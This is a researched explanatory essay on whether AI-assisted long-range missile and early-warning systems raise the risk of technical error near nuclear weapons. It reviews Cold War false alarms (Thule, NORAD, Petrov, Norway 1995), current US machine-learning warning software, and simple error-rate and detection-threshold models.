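# Does AI control of long-range missile systems raise the risk of technical error near nuclear weapons?

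## What the claim says and how to test it

A long-range missile system consists of a missile that can fly hundreds or thousands of kilometres, sensors that watch for an attack, target databases, command posts, a launcher, and the people who run them. Computers have been part of such systems since the early Cold War. Artificial intelligence (AI), meaning here software trained on data rather than written rule by rule, is newer. Armed forces now use it to sort intelligence, propose targets and guide weapons. Land-based medium-range missiles have also come back. The INF Treaty of 1987 banned them for more than three decades, but the United States has recently sent Tomahawk cruise missile launchers to Japan and Norway, over Russian protests.

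Critics warn that a missile system largely controlled by AI could cause a disaster through a technical error, especially where nuclear forces are nearby. A technical error is an unintended wrong output or action caused by hardware, software, data or the way people and machines work together.

The strongest version of the argument has several premises, most of them from an opinion piece in Common Dreams, an American progressive news site. Even software with a high hit rate makes many errors when an intelligence agency feeds it hundreds of thousands of images a day, and the rarer the thing it looks for, the larger the share of its alarms that are false. Its developers cannot say exactly how it weighs the evidence. It also speeds up decisions without improving them. Fersen (2026), in *Der Mensch am Schlüssel reicht nicht*, adds the premise that matters most near nuclear weapons: an officer can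 carry out an authentic order that rests on a false picture of the situation. If AI produced that picture, it has shaped the decision without launching anything, and the usual reassurance that a human turns the key does not address this risk.

### Who makes the claim

Researchers' warnings about AI and nuclear weapons are mostly about something other than missile deployments. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) ask what would happen if a country such as Russia automated the launch of nuclear weapons. They think a government might be tempted to do this because an automated threat is harder to dismiss as a bluff, as their survey of British members of parliament suggests. A Bulgarian summary of their essay, Fakti.bg's *Изкуственият интелект може да направи ядрените заплахи по-убедителни*, lists the technical dangers: computer systems can break down, be hacked or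 misread information. Early-warning systems wrongly reported nuclear attacks during the Cold War, and human judgement stopped the errors from going further. According to the summary, complex AI models could increase these dangers because people struggle to explain or check the models' decisions.

Others reach similar conclusions for different reasons. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, says in The Western Journal's *'More Dangerous Than Nuclear Weapons'* that a single hallucination (a confident output with no basis in fact) could trigger escalation or even nuclear conflict. The political scientist Nathan Orlando argues in the journal *Survival*, as summarised in RTVI's *Американский Think Tank*, that deterrence depends on time, communication and the chance to reconsider, and that automation reduces all three. Isabelle Williams, in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's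 *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026), comes closest to addressing missile systems in general. She worries less about the launch order than about AI in intelligence analysis, targeting and decision support, where it could influence what leaders believe before they make a decision.

The Russian foreign ministry differs from the other sources in that it wants the missiles gone. Its published objections are mostly about range and location. In Xinhua's *Russia warns Japan over U.S. Typhon missile deployment* (2026), ministry spokeswoman Maria Zakharova calls the American launcher in Japan a threat to Russia's security. Insider.gr's *Η Ρωσία επικρίνει τη Ουάσιγκτον για την ανάπτυξη πυραυλικών συστημάτων στη Νορβηγία* reports the ministry's complaint that missiles in Norway could reach Moscow. In Gândul's *Rusia avertizează asupra unui război accidental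 cu NATO*, Russia's ambassador in Oslo warns of a war by miscalculation and blames the lack of military contacts. None of the three reports describes the ministry mentioning AI.

No official or politician appears to have said publicly that AI "largely" controls a particular missile now in the field. The closest statement in English, Russian and German news coverage seems to be Zakharova's in June 2026 about a weapon for striking Russian airbases. According to Kommersant's *МИД заявил о планах НАТО создать оружие для ударов по российским авиабазам*, she said that NATO and Ukraine plan to develop the weapon with AI to guide it to its targets, possibly without "continuous human control". Nobody has deployed it, and the description comes from the government whose airbases it would hit.

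Some of the best evidence against the literal claim also comes from Moscow. Natalia Romashkina heads a research group on information security at IMEMO, a Russian state institute for international relations. In RIA Novosti's *В ИМЭМО РАН рассказали, будут ли США использовать ИИ для запуска ракет* (2026), she says that American military documents do not provide for AI giving the final order to use weapons. AI makes recommendations, and for now a person has to press the button. A Russian researcher has little reason to favour the Pentagon, so her statement carries some weight, though official documents describe policy and crews may act differently in practice. "Largely controlled by AI" is therefore a poor description of any missile known to be in service, if it means that software decides to fire. The claim has to rest on AI's influence over the steps before and after that decision.

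### From warning to response

A missile system passes through a series of stages, and an error at one of them can travel to the next.

The first stage is warning, when satellites and radars look for signs of a launch. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, describes the existing American systems as semi-automated and says AI could help them process, verify and present information. The second stage is assessment, when officers and analysts judge, with or without AI summaries, whether the warning is real and what the other side intends.

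Target choice turns intelligence into a list of targets. The American Maven Smart System, which runs on Palantir software, does much of this work. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the system helped the United States and Israel hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of their war on Iran. At the approval stage, a commander accepts or rejects a target. At launch, a crew, or an automatic sequence the crew has started, releases the missile with the target data loaded.

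In flight, the missile has to navigate and sometimes recognise its target. AI can take over part of that work when jamming blocks satellite navigation or cuts the link to the operator, according to UNN's *Без GPS и постоянной связи*, a Ukrainian report on drones and missiles. An operator can correct a mistake during flight only if the link still works.

In the last stage, the adversary's sensors detect the missile and its officers have to decide what it is. The detection is a warning for them, and the series of stages starts again on their side. An error that wastes one side's missile may therefore look like an attack to the other.

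### Advice, supervision and autonomy

AI control covers any case in which trained software performs or shapes one of these steps. How much it matters depends on what happens when the human does nothing. With a "human in the loop", the software only advises, and the system stays idle until a person approves. With a "human on the loop", the system acts unless a person stops it, so it goes ahead if the supervisor is distracted. When software acts alone, nobody can intervene, either by design or because the communication link is lost. One missile system can contain all three, with software that advises on targets, a supervised launch sequence, and a seeker that nobody can call back in the final seconds of flight.

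An AI system's authority does not necessarily grow with the size of its task. Expert's *Как искусственный интеллект меняет правила ведения войны*, a Russian survey of military AI, ranks its uses in four levels, from computer vision on a single drone up to staff planning, and puts Maven at the top. Yet Maven proposes targets and leaves the decision to an operator, while a cheap drone from the lowest level may keep homing on its target after losing contact. The article also makes a more useful distinction between steering a weapon to an object and deciding which object to attack. For example, a cruise missile that follows terrain to fixed coordinates is highly automatic but does not choose its target.

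Automation is also much older than AI. Schwartz and Horowitz describe Perimeter, or Dead Hand, which the Soviet Union built to guarantee retaliation. If the system detected a nuclear attack on Soviet territory and could not reach the leadership, it passed launch authority to a lower-ranking officer. An engineer can read a rule this simple, test each condition and work out in advance what the system will do. When such software fails, the cause is usually a faulty input or a situation that its author did not think of.

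A trained model has no written rules that explain its behavior. Engineers adjust its many internal weights until its outputs fit a set of examples, and testers then learn how it behaves by trying it on further examples. The main reason for using such a model is that it can cope with clutter for which nobody could write a rule. It can also go wrong on an input that looks ordinary to a person, particularly when conditions in the field differ from the data it was trained on (specialists call this distribution shift). Older software is not safe either, since the false alarms of the Cold War came from machines that followed written rules.

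### What "close to nuclear weapons" means

A missile system is nuclear-adjacent here if the other side could mistake an error by the system for a nuclear attack, or if the error could hit nuclear forces or feed into a nuclear decision. Physical distance from nuclear weapons is only a small part of this. A deployment can become nuclear-adjacent in four ways.

The missiles may be dual-capable, meaning the same type can carry a conventional or a nuclear warhead. Radar can track a missile but can't identify its warhead, which stays unknown until it explodes. If software launched a missile by mistake, the adversary would have to guess which warhead it carried, with little time to do so.

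An AI-controlled long-range missile system may threaten nuclear forces. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* describes American interest in "left of launch" operations, which would disable an enemy's missiles before they leave the ground. It also says that AI is entering the systems that predict when a nuclear launch is coming and what to strike to prevent it. A false alarm from these systems could lead to an attack on nuclear weapons. Even a system that works perfectly gives the other side a reason to fire early.

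An error in a conventional missile system may affect nuclear warning. If a conventional missile unit and the nuclear command use the same sensors or the same AI-written assessments, a misclassification can pass from one to the other without anyone deciding to share it.

The missile site may also be a target of nuclear forces. Russia has said that the American launch sites and command posts in Norway would become targets in a military conflict, although Insider.gr does not report which weapons Russia would use. If an adversary keeps nuclear weapons aimed at such a site, it will also watch the site closely, and it could respond to an accidental launch or a strange burst of activity there with those weapons.

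A single battery can meet several of these conditions, but each requires different evidence. For example, better target recognition might keep a missile away from a nuclear base, but it would not help the adversary determine which warhead is on board.

### Errors that arise and errors that people catch

Testing the claim requires comparing AI with people and older software, because they make mistakes too. The comparison must cover both how often errors arise and how often somebody catches them in time. According to The Western Journal, Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, argued in 2021 that AI could reduce civilian casualties if it recognised targets better than soldiers do. He cited an analysis in which misidentified targets accounted for about half of the civilian casualties examined that American forces had caused in Afghanistan.

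One part is not enough, because the number of errors that get through depends on three quantities. If a system makes *n* judgements in a month, a share *p* of them are wrong, and somebody catches a share *c* of the wrong ones, then *n* × *p* × (1 − *c*) errors get through that month. The numbers below are invented.

| Arrangement | Judgements (*n*) | Error rate (*p*) | Share caught (*c*) | Errors that get through |
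|---|---|---|---|---|
| People and older software | 100 | 5% | 90% | 0.5 |
| AI, equally good checking | 100 | 2% | 90% | 0.2 |
| AI, weaker checking | 100 | 2% | 70% | 0.6 |
| AI at ten times the pace | 1,000 | 2% | 90% | 2.0 |

In every AI row the software is more accurate than what it replaces, but in two of them the result is still worse, in one because people check less carefully and in the other because there is more to check. The quantities also affect each other, since operators get little practice in doubting a machine that is seldom wrong, and a faster machine leaves them less time per case. More than 1,000 targets in 24 hours comes to at least one every minute and a half. Many people share that work and planners prepare some targets long before a war, so the figure doesn't measure how long anyone looked at each target, but it does suggest examining the human checking. Former officials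 told O'Connor that the AI-supported systems in the Iran war largely performed as programmed, but that the people behind them may have been unable to keep up.

In 2026, US forces came close to boarding a Chinese ship after an AI-assisted intelligence report wrongly flagged it as carrying components for nuclear weapons. The software seems to have been a chatbot that an analyst used to help write the report, rather than a system that controls missiles. Someone caught the error, but late. Keating (2026) argues in *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks* that the episode shows the limits of relying on a human in the loop.

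The test also needs two error counts at the warning stage, one for false alarms and one for missed attacks. An operator can nearly always reduce one while increasing the other by changing how much evidence the system requires before it raises an alarm. A claim that AI "reduces error" in warning therefore means little unless the reader knows which kind of error it reduced.

### Why most of the evidence is indirect

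The ideal test would compare *p* and *c* for a real missile unit before and after it adopted AI, but outsiders cannot get these values. Common Dreams' *No World Leader Wants to Push the Nuclear Button* criticizes the continued secrecy of the Pentagon's main AI contracts of 2025 and 2026, which leaves the public to infer what it can from vague disclosures. Soha's *Lầu Năm Góc đã sở hữu loại vũ khí không thể kiểm soát*, a Vietnamese report based on Russian news agency copy, says the Pentagon confirms that it uses AI in operations but gives no details.

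The American strike on a girls' school in Minab, Iran, shows how people interpret an incident when they lack its records. The Russian television report *Россия предупредила ООН об угрозе применения искусственного интеллекта в войнах* (Yakimenko) presents it as the best-known example of what AI does in war. A Ukrainian drone developer in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) sees in it a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare. Soha says only that nobody knows who made the decision and that an AI error is possible. Without the strike's records, an outsider cannot tell a misclassified image from an old database entry, and the two would count very differently in the test.

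Even with full disclosure, the risk would be hard to measure, because an accidental nuclear strike has never happened. If the yearly chance of one were 1 percent, the probability of going eighty years without one would be about 45 percent. At a yearly chance of 2 percent, it would still be about 20 percent. So we can hardly tell a given level of risk from twice that level using the record since 1945, and a few years with AI in the system will add almost no evidence.

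The remaining evidence comes from related cases, each of which resembles an AI-assisted missile system only in some respects. Cold War false alarms involved real nuclear warning systems and real officers, but older software. Laboratory experiments can measure how often people accept a wrong output, but the volunteers usually face no consequences for a mistake. Automated air defence systems have killed people by mistake, but they operate at shorter range and mostly follow fixed rules. How far each case applies depends on how similar the task, the time pressure and the rarity of the event are. Press reports will also tend to make *c* look lower than it is, because a missile that hits a school is reported, while an error that an operator catches usually isn't.

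## Past false alarms in missile warning

The best-documented technical errors near nuclear weapons are false alarms, or warnings of attacks that aren't happening. People arguing about AI often cite five of them, from 1960 to 1995, usually as evidence that a person kept a machine's error from causing a nuclear war. None of the warning systems used machine learning, so the cases are poor evidence of how often a trained model would be wrong, but they are better evidence of how people and equipment catch errors.

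### How early warning works

*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980) contains the fullest public description of the American system. Two US senators wrote it after investigating a run of false alerts. The United States has since replaced much of the equipment.

The first sign of a ballistic missile is the heat of its engine plume, which infrared satellites detect shortly after launch. A computer compares the signal with recordings of earlier Soviet launches. Some minutes later, large ground radars detect the missile itself and track it. An intercontinental missile from the Soviet Union needed about 30 minutes to reach the United States. A missile from a submarine could arrive sooner, so separate radars covered the sea approaches.

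Before officers treat an attack as real, two kinds of sensor that work on different physical principles should agree, a rule called dual phenomenology. Sunlight on a cloud can look like a rocket plume to an infrared sensor, but it does not produce a missile's radar track. A dead satellite returns a radar echo but has no burning engine for an infrared sensor to detect. The rule has two limits. Only infrared satellites can detect an attack in its first minutes, so radar cannot yet confirm their warning. The rule also did not stop the American bomber force from starting its engines before the sensors agreed.

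Four command posts received missile warning data in 1980. The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint American and Canadian headquarters inside a mountain in Colorado, did most of the analysis. The others were the command center in the Pentagon, a backup in Maryland, and the Strategic Air Command (SAC) in Nebraska, which ran the nuclear bombers and land-based missiles. The satellites and the newest coastal radars sent data on submarine-launched missiles directly to all four. Every other sensor reported only to NORAD, which passed its results to the other three.

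Officers then conferred by telephone, at up to three levels. Duty officers held a missile display conference to look at any odd signal. If NORAD's commander thought a threat was possible, a threat assessment conference brought in senior people such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The president would join only at the last level, the missile attack conference. Hart and Goldwater's counts show how the process thinned out the alarms:

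| Type of conference | 1979 | January to June 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Missile display, routine | 1,544 | 2,159 |
| Missile display, possible threat to North America | 78 | 69 |
| Threat assessment | 2 | 2 |
| Missile attack | 0 | 0 |

The possible threats totaled 147 in eighteen months, or about two a week. All were false alarms, as one would expect when attacks are so rare. The satellites had to be sensitive enough to detect every launch, so they also regularly picked up other heat sources in the atmosphere and on the ground. Computer and communications faults also produced false data. NORAD staff guessed that this happened two or three times a year, but nobody kept records before June 1980.

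Real objects triggered two of the four threat assessment conferences, and computer equipment caused the other two. In October 1979 a radar at Mount Hebo in Oregon picked up a rocket body about to fall out of orbit, and the system reported a missile launch. In March 1980 the Soviet Union fired four submarine-launched missiles in an exercise, and one looked from its early path as though it could hit the United States.

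### The moon over Thule, 1960

The first of the northern radar stations, at Thule in Greenland, began initial operation on 1 October 1960. Each of its four scanning antennas sent out two fan-shaped beams, one above the other, and a computer estimated an object's path from the way it passed through them. Four days later the moon rose through the lower beam, and NORAD's display went to alarm level five, the highest at the time. This account comes from Ray's *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*, the Air Defense Command's official history.

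However, the computer gave no predicted points of impact, which a missile attack would have produced, so NORAD's staff treated the alarm as false. The moon took another 20 minutes to reach the upper beam, far longer than a missile would have needed.

No second sensor could have helped catch the error, because the sister stations in Alaska and England were unfinished, infrared warning satellites did not yet cover the Soviet Union, and Thule's own tracking radar, intended partly to reduce false alarms, was not finished until July 1961. The error came to light through a gap in the output of the same system that had made it.

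The Air Force had asked in 1957 for a system that would reject false alarms from meteors and atmospheric phenomena. Engineers later had to keep echoes from the moon out of the computer. Vehicles driving near the antennas, test equipment and pieces of orbiting satellites then set off new alarms, and each cause needed its own fix.

Popular versions of the story are more dramatic. In *The Moon and Nuclear War* (2015), David Wright, writing for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, describes signals of a massive attack "with a certainty of 99.9 percent". Gulf News' *The Sun, the Moon and a 46-Cent Chip* reports dozens of incoming missiles. Ray gives neither figure. Both may be right, but the official history reads more like an account of early technical problems than of a near-catastrophe.

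### NORAD's exercise data, November 1979

On 9 November 1979 NORAD's screens showed a full-scale Soviet attack, with 1,400 missiles according to the National Security Archive at George Washington University. The data came from attack-simulation software that staff were testing on NORAD's working computers, and it got into the regular warning display. The same picture appeared at Strategic Air Command and in the Pentagon. It was convincing because the software's designers had made the simulation look like a real attack, including the strikes on command centers, bombers and missile silos that Wright describes in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (2015).

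The forces reacted within minutes. Ten fighters took off, as did the airborne command post from which the president would direct a nuclear war, though the president was not on board. The Union of Concerned Scientists adds that missile crews went to their highest alert and bomber crews boarded their aircraft.

Satellites and radars showed no attack, which exposed the error within about six minutes, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists. NORAD's briefers later told Senator Hart that their officers had seen "a very high probability" of a false warning almost from the start, though the briefers had an interest in presenting the event as less alarming. According to the headline of the National Security Archive's posting, NORAD concluded after eight minutes that an attack was under way, which is inconsistent with both accounts.

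The cause of the alarm is not settled. Many accounts, including Wright's, attribute it to a technician who loaded a training tape by mistake. The National Security Archive rejects this in *False Warnings of Soviet Missile Attacks during 1979-80 Led to Alert Actions* (2012), which reports that the test data moved to the live display "inexplicably" and that NORAD could not reproduce the failure. Months later, NORAD's commander was still unsure whether a person, a computer or both had been at fault. In either case, somebody had chosen to test on live equipment. NORAD had already asked for a separate test computer, but its superiors had refused for lack of funds. After the alarm, the Air Force spent $16 million on one, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office (GAO).

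Accounts of this case usually include a story about Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser. His military assistant, William Odom, woke him at three in the morning with a call reporting 250 Soviet missiles, then called again to report 2,200. A minute before Brzezinski planned to call the president, Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems showed no launches. Robert Gates, a former member of Carter's staff, dates the calls to November 1979, while Kimball (2019), of the Arms Control Association, dates them to 3 June 1980. The later date seems more likely because the June alarm began at 2:26 in the morning and Odom noted that he had listened to the officers' conference call that night. The June fault also produced numbers like 2,200, though not numbers like 250.

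### The failed chip, June 1980

NORAD tested its lines to the other command posts by sending them messages all day. The messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. On 3 June, a 46-cent chip in a small computer that prepared the messages began randomly replacing some of the zeros with 2s.

The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memorandum from Defense Secretary Harold Brown to President Carter, is the main source for the sequence of events that night. SAC's display showed two submarine-launched missiles, and after 18 seconds the number began to climb, soon reaching 200. In less than two minutes SAC had ordered its bomber crews to go to their aircraft and start the engines. The display cleared, but six minutes after the first signal it showed 2,020 missiles, this time as detections by the northern radars. The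 Pentagon's screen was blank until the twelfth minute, when it showed 200 missiles. Shortly afterwards it showed 220 intercontinental missiles, all of which had supposedly already landed.

By then the officers had little doubt that the alarm was false, because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers didn't fit the pattern of an attack, and the command posts were seeing different attacks. According to the fact sheet on the incident that Brzezinski (1980) forwarded to the Pentagon, several sensor systems fed the command posts directly, so officers could see for themselves that nothing was coming. The Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference partly to make sure that everyone knew this. Calling it triggered further precautions, and the airborne command post in the Pacific took off after NORAD had confirmed that there was no threat. SAC ended its alert after 33 minutes.

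NORAD's own screen never showed the false missiles because its data came by a different route. This helped its staff judge the situation, but it also kept them from seeing what their computers were sending to everyone else.

Three days later NORAD ran the system in the same configuration to find the fault, and it returned. A program installed after 3 June to catch any recurrence failed to stop it. SAC's crews started their engines again and stood down after 17 minutes. The GAO counts this as a fifth threat assessment conference, but Brown's memorandum mentions only a display conference, which supports Hart and Goldwater's lower figure.

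According to the GAO, NORAD had too few software checks on outgoing messages. NORAD added checks, gave its staff a display of the messages it was sending, and stopped testing its lines with blank attack warnings. The GAO's 1985 testimony, *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System*, found that false events were still occurring.

Hart and Goldwater write that the United States was "in no way" close to unleashing nuclear war. In the same 1985 testimony, the GAO judged that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". The two statements are compatible because starting a bomber's engines is far from launching an attack, but an adversary might still notice it. An anonymous US defense official speaking to reporters at the time would not rule out that Soviet duty officers could set off a chain reaction.

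### Stanislav Petrov and the Oko satellites, 1983

On 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at Serpukhov-15, the bunker that received data from the Soviet Oko warning satellites. The computer reported five American missile launches, one after another (Sweeney, 2022, *Alert showed 5 US nukes inbound*). The usual explanation for the false alarm is that sunlight reflected from high clouds reached the satellite at an unlucky angle.

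Petrov later said he had telephoned his superiors after two minutes and told them the alarm was false. He had learned in training that an American attack would involve hundreds of missiles, and neither the operators watching the satellite picture nor ground radar had confirmed the alarm. The lack of radar confirmation meant little so early in a missile's flight. His judgement rested mainly on the small number of missiles reported and on his distrust of a new system.

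*The Man Who Saved the World*, a short account by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, suggests that Petrov's decision may have prevented an all-out nuclear war. The strongest objection is that the Soviet Union had organized its forces to absorb a first strike and then retaliate. A warning could lead to a preliminary command that made the forces ready to fire, but a launch required nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. Petrov also could not have kept the alarm from his superiors, because the computer passed it up the chain automatically, and at least three higher command centers would have assessed it. Bruce Blair, an American specialist on nuclear command, disagreed with this objection because he thought that Soviet leaders with a couple of minutes to decide would have chosen to retaliate if their officers had told them of an attack.

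*The feat of lieutenant colonel Petrov* (2020), from the Russian think tank PIR Center, argues that Petrov's only duty was to report and that his superiors would have checked the signal against other sensors. It cites a retired general, Vasily Lata, who says the satellites were still on trial and not yet part of the decision chain. It also notes that Petrov's interviews differ on whether he could use the operators' observations, whether his post had a red button and why he left the army. The article is a polemic against Western coverage and depends heavily on letters from one general. Its description of Petrov's duties is nevertheless consistent with more sympathetic accounts, though Lata's claim about the satellites is harder to reconcile with an alarm that went up automatically.

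None of this means Petrov decided badly. Oko's designers were proud that computers rather than people assessed the signals. Petrov contradicted the computer without knowing what his superiors would do. A semi-official Russian history mentions a serious false alarm that year, which it dates to July, and a "stern conversation" between the defense minister and the chief designer. Nobody knows what would have happened if Petrov had confirmed the attack.

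### The Norwegian research rocket, 1995

On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a large research rocket from Andøya, in northern Norway, to study the northern lights. Russian radar operators saw an object that climbed like an American missile fired from a submarine. Norway had announced the launch to Russia and other countries weeks earlier, but the radar crews had not received the notice. The alarm reached President Boris Yeltsin, who said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase, the portable terminal for authorizing a launch, for the first time.

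Within minutes, continued tracking showed that the rocket was not heading for Russia. It came down in the sea near Spitsbergen about 24 minutes after launch. Russia does not appear to have published an inquiry like the American ones, so it is hard to say whether Yeltsin's advisers ever thought an attack was likely. The radar correctly detected a real rocket. The error was in the interpretation, and a message already in Moscow would have corrected it.

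### What exposed the errors

| Case | Type of fault | Second kind of sensor | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thule, 1960 | Real object, wrongly classified | None yet | Missing impact predictions |
| NORAD, 1979 | Test data in a live system | Showed no attack | Comparison with satellites and radars |
| NORAD, 1980 | Hardware fault in outgoing messages | Showed no attack | Comparison with the sensors, and conflicting displays |
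| Oko, 1983 | Natural light, wrongly classified | Too early for radar to help | Petrov's judgement |
| Norway, 1995 | Real rocket, lost notice | Role unclear | Tracking of its path |

The two-sensor rule worked best against faults inside the computers. In 1979 and 1980 the sensors were working properly, and anyone who checked their direct output could see that it showed no missiles. When a sensor detects a real object, such as the moon or a rocket, the rule works only if a second sensor can observe the same object in time. There was no such sensor at Thule, and Petrov had to decide before a second sensor could confirm or rule out the warning.

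Agreement between checks is good evidence of an attack only if the checks are independent. In November 1979, officers at several command posts saw the same apparent attack, but a single computer system had supplied the data to all of them. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one fault defeats several checks that seem separate. The 1980 fault was easier to spot because it was random and sent different numbers to different places. If the faulty chip had sent every post the same plausible number, the officers would have had one less clue that the warning was false.

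### Did human judgement save the day?

American officials immediately credited the people in the warning system. Brown told Carter that the "human safeguards" had worked well, and Hart and Goldwater concluded that the human part of the system had corrected the mechanical part. The five cases partly support this view, since no officer in any of them treated the alarm as sufficient reason to attack.

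Human "judgement" took several different forms in these false alarms. At NORAD in 1979 and 1980 it mostly meant comparing one display with another, a procedure that software can partly carry out. In June 1980, SAC's duty officer had orders to alert the bombers on any indication of attack, and he followed them even though the sensors showed nothing. SAC then improved this human safeguard by changing the orders so that, under most conditions, he had to compare the two sources of data first. Only Petrov's decision depended mainly on one person's sense that something was wrong, and the record of his case is the most disputed.

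People also caused some of the alarms. Staff tested attack software on a live warning system after others refused to fund a separate one. Designers made a line-test message that differed from a warning of nuclear war only in its digits. Engineers looking for the chip fault triggered the false alarm again on the operational network. In 1995, someone in Russia failed to pass on a letter giving notice of a Norwegian rocket launch.

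The officers were also working in fairly good conditions. Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, argues that the same false alerts could have ended worse during a political crisis or if Soviet missile tests had coincided with them. Hart and Goldwater noticed "an air of confusion" in the command posts even after everyone knew the June data were wrong, and they asked whether the staff could have handled a real attack that began with stray data. Brown worried that repeated false alarms would make people ignore a genuine one. An operator who dismisses every warning would have been right in all five cases, so the record cannot show how well human judgement guards against a missed attack.

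Because the systems followed written rules, engineers could usually find the cause of a false alarm and remove it, for example by filtering out radar echoes from the moon or changing the format of a message. They did not always succeed. In July 1980, Defense Secretary Harold Brown told President Carter that NORAD had been unable to make a chip suspected of causing false alarms fail again in tests.

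## What machine learning changes in missile warning

Engineers automated missile warning long before they had machine learning. In the 1970s, software for the American Defense Support Program (DSP) satellites identified missile plumes by their infrared signatures, according to Hays's *On the Precipice* (2026), a report for the Federation of American Scientists. The US Space Force has only just retired the last two satellites (Albon, *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites*, 2026).

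In missile warning, a model is trained on recordings of launches and of things that look like launches. This changes how engineers repair the software. Once engineers knew that the moon returned an echo at Thule, they could write a rule to keep it out of the computer. With a trained model, they usually have to add examples, retrain it and check that the new version hasn't become worse at something else.

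### What the United States has in use

The clearest documented case is FORGE (Future Operationally Resilient Ground Evolution), the ground software that turns infrared satellite images into missile tracks. On 23 September 2025, a Space Force warning squadron in Colorado accepted a new version for operational use. SciTec (2025), the contractor that wrote the processing software, says the software has "AI/ML throughout the stack". It also says the new processing makes the system far more sensitive, so operators can detect more missiles, including stealthier ones, sooner and track them for longer.

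That is a sales claim from a press release. Space Systems Command, which buys equipment for the Space Force, did not mention AI in its announcement. U.S. Space Force's *Space Operations Command Achieves Key Milestone with Operational Acceptance of FORGE Delivery* calls the delivery "more automated". Given how specific SciTec's description is, FORGE probably runs some trained models, but the company doesn't explain which steps they perform or give a false-alarm rate.

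FORGE had yet to take on its most sensitive job, supporting the round-the-clock strategic warning mission run by the 2nd Space Warning Squadron. According to Sodders, in *Sense, Make Sense, Win*, the plan was for it to do so by early 2027. Breaking Defense's *Space Force FORGEing ahead with missile warning ground system* (2025) quotes the program's manager, Dan Groller, as saying that FORGE will fully replace the older strategic system once its command-and-control part is ready, which he expected in 2028.

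Northrop Grumman has developed a separate filter for the Space-Based Infrared System (SBIRS), the satellites that followed DSP. The filter compares a track's speed, shape and altitude with profiles of known missiles and marks the tracks that probably aren't missiles (Defense News, *Northrop harnesses machine learning to aid Space Force missile parsing*, 2024). An operator then decides. Northrop aimed to deliver the filter in early 2025, but the Space Force does not appear to have publicly confirmed that its crews use it.

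### What is still a plan

In September 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, asked companies for software to combine radar, satellite images, live video and classified intelligence reports into one picture of space and missile threats. According to Military Times' *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (2026), the software should show results within five seconds of the data arriving, preferably within two, and attach a confidence score to each alert. Some alerts would go to analysts, some to supervisors of an automatic process, and some straight to other machines, where they could set off an automated step before anyone had read them.

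Other plans are vaguer. Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Czar Sees AI Role To Speed Up Decision-Making* reports that senior officers see a key role for AI in the command system of Golden Dome, the planned US missile shield. The Space Force also has a general framework for AI, which Edwards describes in *Space Force Adopts AI Framework to Strengthen Decision-Making* (2026). The framework's examples include tools that help missile warning operators identify the threats they track, but this is weak evidence that crews have such tools.

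Strategic Command, which runs American nuclear forces, has promised limits on its use of AI. Hays quotes its then commander, Anthony Cotton, who told the Senate in March 2025 that a human would stay in the loop for every action "critical to informing and executing" a president's decisions on nuclear weapons. A missile alert informs the president, so the promise, taken literally, would rule out fully automated handling of any alert that could reach a nuclear conference. Cotton's successor, Richard Correll, has said that AI will not replace people for key decisions and that the United States is "not where we need to be yet" in deploying new technology, according to GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander*.

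Hays also writes that the United States has made no explicit policy decision to put AI into the critical decision points of nuclear command. Paul Scharre and Michael Depp write in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (War on the Rocks, 2026) that nuclear operations are "clearly taking a back seat" in the Pentagon's adoption of AI, behind planning, intelligence analysis and office work. Both statements are compatible with FORGE, since satellite image processing comes before the decision points. A model at that stage can still determine what the people at the decision points see.

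### Russia and China

Much less is public about Russia and China, and a good part of it comes from Americans. Gebara (2026) told a US House committee in written testimony that China is shifting toward a launch-on-warning posture, in which a country may fire its nuclear missiles when its sensors indicate an attack, before the first warhead lands. Such a posture makes a false alarm more dangerous whether or not a trained model processes the sensor data.

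Scharre and Depp note that China publicly agreed with the United States in November 2024 that humans must keep control of nuclear weapons. The agreement is about the decision to use the weapons, so AI in the warning system could be consistent with it. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, two former American officials discuss why Russia might need an automated nuclear chain of command when the United States doesn't, but a motive to automate retaliation is poor evidence that Russian radars use machine learning. China and Russia keep their warning systems secret, so the lack of public evidence shows little about how much AI they use.

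### How a score becomes an alarm

A detector usually starts by scoring how closely each signal resembles a missile. Somebody has to choose a threshold, the score at which the system raises an alarm.

Suppose, for simplicity, that the scores of harmless signals form a bell curve centered on 0 and the scores of real missiles form one centered on 4, each with a standard deviation of 1. The curves overlap a little, so no threshold separates them perfectly.

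| Threshold | Harmless signals that raise an alarm | Missiles that the system misses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.9% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 15.9% |

Moving the threshold only exchanges one kind of error for the other. To reduce both, the detector has to separate the two curves more. If missiles scored around 6 instead of 4, a threshold of 3 would produce each kind of error just 0.1 percent of the time. Better separation is the main technical promise of machine learning here. A claim of greater "sensitivity", like SciTec's, is hard to interpret without error rates, because either a lower threshold or a better model would make a detector more sensitive.

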